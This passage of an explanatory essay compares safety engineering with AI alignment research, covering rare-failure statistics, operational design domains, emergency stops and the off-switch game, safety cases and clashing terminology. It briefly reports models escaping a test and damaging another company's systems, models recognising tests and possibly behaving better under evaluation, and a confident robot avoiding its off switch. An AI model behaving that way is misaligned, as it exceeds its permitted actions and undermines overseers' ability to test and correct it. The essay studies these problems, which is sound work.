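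| Fairness in machine learning | 6/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness means coping with distribution shift, such as the new lamps in the warehouse. A car safety engineer who saw the top row might think it absurd, since a car that fails in unfamiliar conditions kills people. But the scores are for existential safety, which Critch had carefully separated from safety in general. The score also concerns the value of additional research, which can be low even when the property itself matters a great deal. Critch's reasoning was roughly this:

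1. Companies can't sell AI products that break down when conditions change, so they will pay for robustness research anyway.
2. Most of the existential risk comes from many AI systems and institutions interacting, which robustness research largely ignores.
3. So one more contribution to robustness research does little for existential safety.

Human-robot interaction scores higher because it forces researchers to think about real people. Critch thought that most AI researchers should move into it, and that there was a more than 1% chance that they would if, say, 100 more researchers made this their goal. But some of the research could help machines deceive people.

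The argument still works if "existential safety" is replaced with its definition, so the disagreement is real. Rohin Shah, whose newsletter summarised the post, disputed at least the relative ranking. Shah had earlier put the risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment at 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent them, a figure that was low mainly because developers already have strong incentives to avoid such failures. Shah might therefore agree with the post about incentives. In that case, Shah thought, the main disagreement would be about governance, where Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary institutions would cope.

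Critch's first premise is most convincing for failures that customers notice. The robot that promptly takes solvent to the heater looks successful until somebody checks, so the market gives less incentive to find out which goal a system has learned. Critch's own argument also shows why robustness matters. A million operations can be safe only if each one is extremely safe, and Critch asked how anybody could know this from 1,000 safe trials when the setting keeps changing. Critch called this problem a special case of the robustness question, and mainly for that reason gave the area 4/10 for educational value.

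### "Not that crazy safety stuff"

David Krueger reports a recent conversation in which a researcher said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The researcher seems to think that safety research is about machines killing everyone, that alignment research is about getting models to do what people want, and that somebody can do alignment research without taking safety research seriously.

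With the words replaced, the remark becomes "I get models to do what people want, and I don't work on human extinction". That is consistent, and it describes many people's jobs. Only the word "crazy" is still dismissive, and the researcher gave no reason for it, at least in Krueger's account.

Krueger thinks the same researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier. Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis described "AI alignment" as the newer and more popular term, and the one more specific to existential risk. The researcher was therefore using the work's own name to distance themselves from it. This could matter in practice, because someone who trains models to follow instructions has good reason to ask whether the models will still do so when nobody is testing them, but may skip papers on that question if they are labelled "safety".

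This is a single remark, reported by someone on the other side, so it is weak evidence of how common the attitude is. A preference for "alignment" also doesn't show what a speaker thinks about extinction. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also prefers "alignment" to "safety", for nearly the opposite reason. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most tasks. The post objects that "safe" covers only part of the problem and leads people to think that a safe but useless AGI would be a victory.

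### "Hand-wringing about safety"

In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, argued in a speech on AI that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Building would, and Vance mentioned reliable power plants and chip factories. Two months later Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who objected to merging alignment with safety, took up the line with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that such talk damages much more than AI safety research:

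1. Safety engineering exists to prevent critical systems from causing harm, and the properties it has come to require, such as reliability and robustness, are what keep power plants and weapons working.
2. AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used "safety" for something else, namely alignment and speculation about what future models could do.
3. This has separated the word from its engineering context, so a politician can ridicule it as hand-wringing.
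4. The ridicule also falls on safety engineering, without which nobody would have the reliable power plants that Vance wants.

Vance's line relies on the word "safety" if a listener takes it to be about power plants. If "safety" were replaced with "analysing how a reactor might fail", nobody could present it as an alternative to building a reliable reactor. If Vance meant that AI regulation would slow American companies down, that is a policy claim people can debate without using the word "safety".

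Khlaaf and West's second argument is about terms that companies borrowed from engineering, such as "safety case". A 2025 framework from Google DeepMind mentions a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and West object that this reverses the proper order, in which a public decision about how much risk is tolerable sets the target and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. An official who reads that a military system has a "safety case" may approve it because of the phrase alone.

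They take their model of such a decision from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and pioneered risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should add no more than about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. In a warehouse with 50 staff, that would be one death in 200 years. An engineer can check a design against such a number, but an assessor has nothing to measure when a company promises that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". Starr also held that in a democracy technical experts should only estimate the risk, and elected and regulatory bodies should decide how much to accept.

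The argument about borrowed terms is the stronger of the two. The first argument depends on a chain of causes that Khlaaf and West don't establish. They quote the speech and show that AI researchers use "safety" differently, but they don't show that this usage led to the speech, or that any power plant or weapons programme relaxed its standards afterwards. Their main military example, a US Department of Defense task force that tested AI models by their general capabilities, finished its work before Vance spoke.

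Krueger explains the attacks on the word differently. He argues that early safety work on language models gave a lot of attention to racial and gender bias, which made it easier for politicians and technology companies to present "AI safety" as a partisan cause. If Krueger is right, talk of extinction had less to do with the attacks than Khlaaf and West suppose. Both accounts could be partly true, but neither includes evidence of what listeners thought the word meant.

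The paper says that alignment is about a system's intent and should not be mixed up with safety, but its definition of safety requires engineers to prevent hazards that come from "the system intent itself". A robot that has learned to take solvent to a heater is such a hazard. It is odd to exclude from safety the people who study how systems come to have such goals, even if their methods are still immature.

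Some of the dangers are also no longer speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked and damaged another company's systems, which no engineer had specified. This doesn't answer Khlaaf and West's complaint about thresholds, since the companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

Safety engineers don't all agree with Khlaaf and West either. York's centre for autonomous systems has published its own method of building safety cases for AI, which Khlaaf and West also fault for lacking concrete risk thresholds. Safety engineers still seriously dispute whether anybody can make a safety case for a general-purpose model before society has decided how safe it must be.

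### Unfamiliar words and low concern

A few documented cases can't show how often vocabulary is the reason for a dismissal. The most direct survey evidence is Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with AI safety concepts and their objections to the field. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.

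Of the experts Field surveyed, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, as in Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such concepts. The experts fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Field suggested that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining the basic concepts.

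The correlation could arise because people dismiss what they have never had explained to them. It could equally arise because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence, while those who find the worry silly stop reading early. A third factor, such as having colleagues who talk about these risks, could produce both the vocabulary and the concern. The comparison between those who knew the term and those who didn't is also imprecise, because 21 per cent of 111 is only about 23 people.

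People can recognise a term without understanding it, and understand it without agreeing with those who use it. Critch knew what robustness researchers meant and still gave their field one out of ten, and Khlaaf and West studied the AI companies' use of "safety" closely and reject it. To find out how much explanation changes minds, a researcher could explain the terms to a randomly chosen half of a group of engineers, then compare how concerned the two halves were some months later.

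## Shared problems under different names

In 2026 a systems safety engineer who also worries about extinction from advanced AI posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about how far systems safety and AI risk research have drifted apart. Much of the engineer's work on autonomous machines is imagining how a system could follow its requirements in the narrowest and least helpful way. AI risk researchers would call this behavior specification gaming or reward hacking. The engineer thinks the two fields mostly use different language for the same failure.

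The engineer's claim is plausible for reward hacking. The warehouse robot that scanned one parcel 600 times an hour exploited a missing requirement, whatever we call the problem. But the engineer argued from working experience, without comparing cases in detail, and conceded that many safety engineers underestimate how new the alignment problem is. The claim holds less well for four other problems that both fields study.

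### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a machine fails with the same probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 0.3% limit in the alignment section, for a language model that passed 1,000 test instructions, came from this rule. To show this way that the warehouse robot seriously injures somebody on fewer than one trip in a million, its maker would need three million trips without such an injury. At 500 trips a day, that takes more than 16 years.

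In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths.

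Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, which is close to the lower figure. But the calculation applies only if nobody died in that time and the software and roads stayed the same.

When the RAND report came out, Peter Bishop (2016) suggested on the System Safety mailing list, in the thread *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, counting crashes instead of deaths, because driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags. Crashes are so much more common than deaths that about a million miles would be enough. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that this works only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often. In December 2025, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman added that an average rate can hide a shift of risk from one group of people to another, or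 negligent driving that the public won't accept.

The same rule applies to language models, which are used far more often. If a model answers 10,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion prompts. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the rule to a system that translates written requirements into a formal engineering notation. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, and the paper puts its failure rate below about 0.5% for cases like those tested.

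A prompt that a language model usually refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated that probability for each test prompt, which gives more information than checking whether a single answer is harmful. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows.

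Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in 10⁶ tries and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will work about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60. Results from a test in which nothing went wrong can therefore be used to predict failures at a larger scale. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of the misuse cases. The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

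Others measure rare failures by steering tests towards them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) samples failure-prone inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling, which gives precise estimates of error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) borrows subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate the small chance that a structure fails. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can become four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each, which a few hundred samples can measure. The paper uses this method to find prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. Because the prompts came from a mathematical recipe rather than from users, the paper presents its results as "controlled reference measures,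 not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

OpenAI's approach is closer to road testing. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took recent conversations from users who allow this, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write one. From about 1.3 million conversations, they predicted how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release, and the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and behaviour just below that limit could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

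Searching for failures is a separate task from measuring how often they occur. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an old study of IBM software. About a third of the faults in nine large products would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A list of prompts that break a language model therefore doesn't show how often it will fail. Zhao adds that reliability depends on the user, because two people running the same program may encounter its faults at very different rates.

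The comparison with road testing fails for language models because some users search for prompts that will break a model and share them, and because models recognise many tests. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional test material as a test, against 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 10,000 prompts without a failure may not support any upper limit on its failure rate in use.

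### Outside the tested conditions

When a driverless car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, it should carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the shoulder. Machine learning researchers describe something similar as out-of-distribution detection. The software estimates whether its current input is unlike its training data and, if so, asks a person for help or falls back on a cautious policy. The warehouse robot would do much the same thing under either approach if a worker sent it into the wet loading yard. A safety engineer would want it to notice that it had left its domain and stop, while a machine learning researcher would want it to notice that the yard was unfamiliar and call the staff.

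But the two boundaries differ, because an operational design domain is a written list of conditions and a training distribution is whatever the data happened to contain. When the staff moved the solvent cabinet and put a heater in its place, the robot stayed inside its domain all weekend, since the floor was dry and the lights were normal, although it had never encountered this arrangement in training. Conversely, a robot trained on thousands of simulated wet floors would be within its training distribution in the yard, but it still would not be permitted to drive there.

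The second boundary is also harder to detect. AI risk researchers tried out-of-distribution detectors on CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of collecting the coin. Sophisticated detectors did worse than a simple rule of asking for help when a level was taking a long time. The warehouse robot would not trigger that rule, because it takes the solvent to the heater promptly.

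A system can become more cautious without becoming much less helpful. Researchers told language-model agents that they could quit a task, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. The agents' safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness ratings fell by only 0.03. A chatbot can usually quit without causing harm, but a car that quits in traffic still has to reach somewhere safe.

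Khlaaf proposes giving general-purpose AI models operational design domains too. The developer would describe:

- the application, such as health or manufacturing
- the people involved, from end users to the people whose data the system uses
- the routes by which information gets in and out
- characteristics such as age and disability that could expose people to unequal treatment
- the assets that need protection

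Each intended use would then have its own risk assessment. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The description for the warehouse robot's language model would have to mention visiting children as well as trained packers, and notes taped to crates as well as spoken orders. These details caused trouble in earlier examples.

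A map and a rain sensor can detect most limits of a car's domain, so it is easier to enforce than a language model's. A language model's domain may be "warehouse orders", which includes the order to take solvent to the would-be poisoner, so restricting the model to its domain would not block that order.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post on an AI risk forum, raises a more basic objection. Its author, an AI risk researcher, once worked as a physicist beside engineers building a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what the sensor had to do and in what conditions. The post argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon, because its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. The author still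 believes that engineers' methods are the only known way to get something right on the first attempt, and concludes that AI developers need an equivalent, but doesn't know what it would be.

One reader suggested aiming for 99.99% success on narrow tasks. The author replied that reliability and robustness are different, since a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and 10% reliable in cold rain. Khlaaf would presumably limit the car to conditions where it is reliable. The author expects enormous commercial pressure to use it in other conditions anyway, so the two disagree more about how companies will behave than about engineering.

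### The stop button

The emergency stop on an industrial machine is a red button that removes power from the motors, either at once or after a controlled stop. The machine then stays off until somebody resets it. Engineers worry about broken wires, contacts that stick, and buttons out of reach. They measure the remaining danger as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function is unavailable when needed. For a rarely used function at safety integrity level 3, the IEC 61508 standard requires a probability below 1 in 1,000. This approach treats a failure of the button as unrelated to the cause of the behavior that made somebody press it.

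Learning can undermine that assumption even in a machine that does nothing we would call reasoning. If workers in one narrow aisle often press the button, and each press makes the robot miss a delivery, training will tend to favour other aisles, and the robot's routes will depend on the button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some learning algorithms still arrive at the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, while others need a modification to do so.

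The off-switch problem begins when the machine's own calculations include the button. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which can't fetch coffee when it is off, is the standard illustration. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues turned it into mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, but it isn't sure what U is. It has three options:

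- act at once, which is worth E[U], the average over its beliefs about U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or press the switch

If the person knows U and presses the switch exactly when U is negative, the value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as high as the value of either other option, and strictly higher whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

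Suppose the warehouse robot has a bottle of solvent for table 4. Because something may have changed, it estimates an 80% chance that the delivery is worth 10 points and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Delivering immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, because the staff would stop a bad delivery. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone, even if it isn't programmed to obey.

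Waiting is less valuable if the staff make mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which is less than the 2 from acting without waiting once e exceeds about 43%. The threshold is much lower for a confident robot: one that is 99% sure the delivery is good should act without waiting once the staff's error rate passes about 3%. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing from the switch, and does worse by waiting if the staff might be wrong.

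Engineers improve an emergency stop by making its wiring more reliable and keeping it independent of the software. That still works on the warehouse robot, because software cannot hold a relay closed once its power is gone. But wiring doesn't help if the robot keeps the staff from noticing that something is wrong. The button also stops only the wheels and the arm, while the language model giving the orders may be running on a server elsewhere. In the off-switch game, whether the switch fails also depends on whether it is needed, because a robot that is confident in a wrong goal has the most reason to avoid the switch when somebody should press it.

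The theory assumes a robot that is uncertain about people's preferences and treats their decision to press the switch as evidence of what they want. Hubinger saw no clear way to build such an agent.

### Arguing from evidence

British law made safety cases a familiar part of engineering. Nuclear plant operators must have one, and railway operators had to produce them from 1994. In a safety case, the operator claims that a particular plant or railway is acceptably safe, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence such as tests, calculations and inspection records. For the warehouse robot, the smaller claims might be that the maker has found the significant hazards, that the robot can stop before hitting a person, and that the stop button works.

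AI risk researchers have adopted the safety case. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments developers could make that an advanced model is safe. Three of these arguments are that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, and that the model is trustworthy and would not cause harm even if it could. For the model in the warehouse robot, these might become "it doesn't know how to make a nerve agent", "a separate filter blocks dangerous orders" and "it would refuse such an order even without the filter".

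The evidence in a safety case for a machine comes mainly from models of cause and effect, which trace how a fault in one part leads to a failure in another. Nobody can yet trace faults this way inside a large neural network. Some engineers therefore distinguish "safe use of AI", which surrounds a learned component with conventional safeguards, from "safe AI", which tries to make the learned component trustworthy. The more of a system is learned, the more its safety case depends on "safe AI", for which credible evidence is scarce. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), presented at a conference organised by the UK's AI Safety Institute, applies experience with systems such as aircraft flight controls to the assurance of AI.

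The criticism from York is about scope. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues (2025) want a safety case to cover the whole system in its setting, and to address matters such as privacy and fairness as well as safety. A sound argument that the robot's language model can't help with a nerve agent doesn't address the danger to the worker whose hand was on table 4. Habli had acknowledged a difficulty with this wider scope a year earlier, when Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether the people who work on safety-critical systems can realistically take on AI's moral, social and economic harms as well.

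A developer of general-purpose models could reply that it can't list every setting, and that it doesn't need to if it argues from inability. A model that can't explain how to make a nerve agent can't do so in a warehouse or a hospital. This answer holds as long as the inability lasts, but several developers announced in 2025 that they could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. An argument from controls does depend on the setting, because the filter has to be running and somebody has to respond when it raises an alarm. The engineers' criticism therefore applies to more of the safety case as models become more capable.

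Engineers have also learned that a safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that caused the fire.

### Which terms translate

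The same term can also mean different things in different fields. Khlaaf gives the example of "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the phrase usually means probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf would call boundary testing or stress testing. Someone who reads that a company has "red-teamed" its warehouse robot might wrongly conclude that the company's security staff have practised dealing with an intruder.

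| Engineering term | AI term | Do they mean the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | Specification gaming | Nearly. Both involve a gap in the requirements, but gaming also implies that a system found the gap and used it |
| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Asking for help, or a cautious fallback | Nearly. The car has to reach a safer state even if nobody answers |
| Operational testing | Deployment simulation | Nearly. The replayed conversations come from users of an older model |
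| Operational design domain | Training distribution | No. One is a list of permitted conditions, the other is what the data contained |
| Emergency stop | Off switch | No. Only the off-switch problem involves a machine that takes the button into account |
| Reliability | Robustness | No. A system can be reliable in one set of conditions and fail as soon as they change |
| Control, as in steering | Control, as in containing an untrusted model | No |
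| Red teaming in cybersecurity | Red teaming of a model | No. One tests the defenders, the other tests the model's outputs |
| Hazard | Threat | Partly. A threat comes from security work and can be one type of hazard |
| Safety case for a plant | Safety case for a model | Partly. The form is the same, but a model often has no stated setting |

### Attempts at a common vocabulary

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) called for a shared language that people at all levels of society could use. Several groups have since tried to provide part of such a language.

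The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines terms for a document that many governments read, but nobody else is bound by it. Companies can cite the wording of ISO/IEC 22989 in contracts and in other standards, but the parties to a contract still have to agree which circumstances the ISO definition of robustness covers.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve the security of AI. A standard taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance. The experts apparently thought it would be a modest improvement that would take little effort. The rankings come from only 14 people at the main workshop and seven more who judged how difficult each project would be.

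Gekker and colleagues list ambiguous terms. "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effect of AI on national security, and "control" can mean steering AI in general or a specific set of safeguards. They propose a glossary of competing definitions, surveys of how people use the terms, and tests of whether new definitions improve understanding. They also warn against standardising too early, because some disputes over words reflect real disagreements that a definition would only hide.

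Their own definition of "AI security" shows how hard the job is, because it includes containing potentially malicious AI agents. Lin and colleagues had defined the term as a system's ability to withstand attacks. A warehouse robot whose language model tries to deceive the staff is a security problem under the first definition, but under the second only if somebody has tampered with it.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, proposes a unified definition under which a system is safe if it remains controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned despite random faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and errors in its models. It suggests measuring controllability partly by how often a system satisfies its control barrier functions, and alignment by how often it completes tasks under a reward model based on human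 preferences. The definition thus covers both the certificates used in control theory and the alignment studied in AI research.

The definition also counts alignment as part of safety, which Khlaaf disputes. Harm isn't part of the definition. Feng and colleagues describe alignment as agreement between a system's behaviour and human intent. A robot that carries solvent to a poisoner as instructed could therefore meet all four conditions, provided it stays under full control, gives readable reasons and has a working fallback. Measuring alignment with a reward model also leaves room for reward hacking.

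Feng and colleagues note that English speakers often confuse "safety" and "security", and that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. They think the distinction matters less for robots, because a laser aimed at a distance sensor to blind it can cause the same collision as an unlucky reflection. That is true for the person the robot hits, but the engineer still has to know the cause, because some defences, such as a checksum, work only against accidents.
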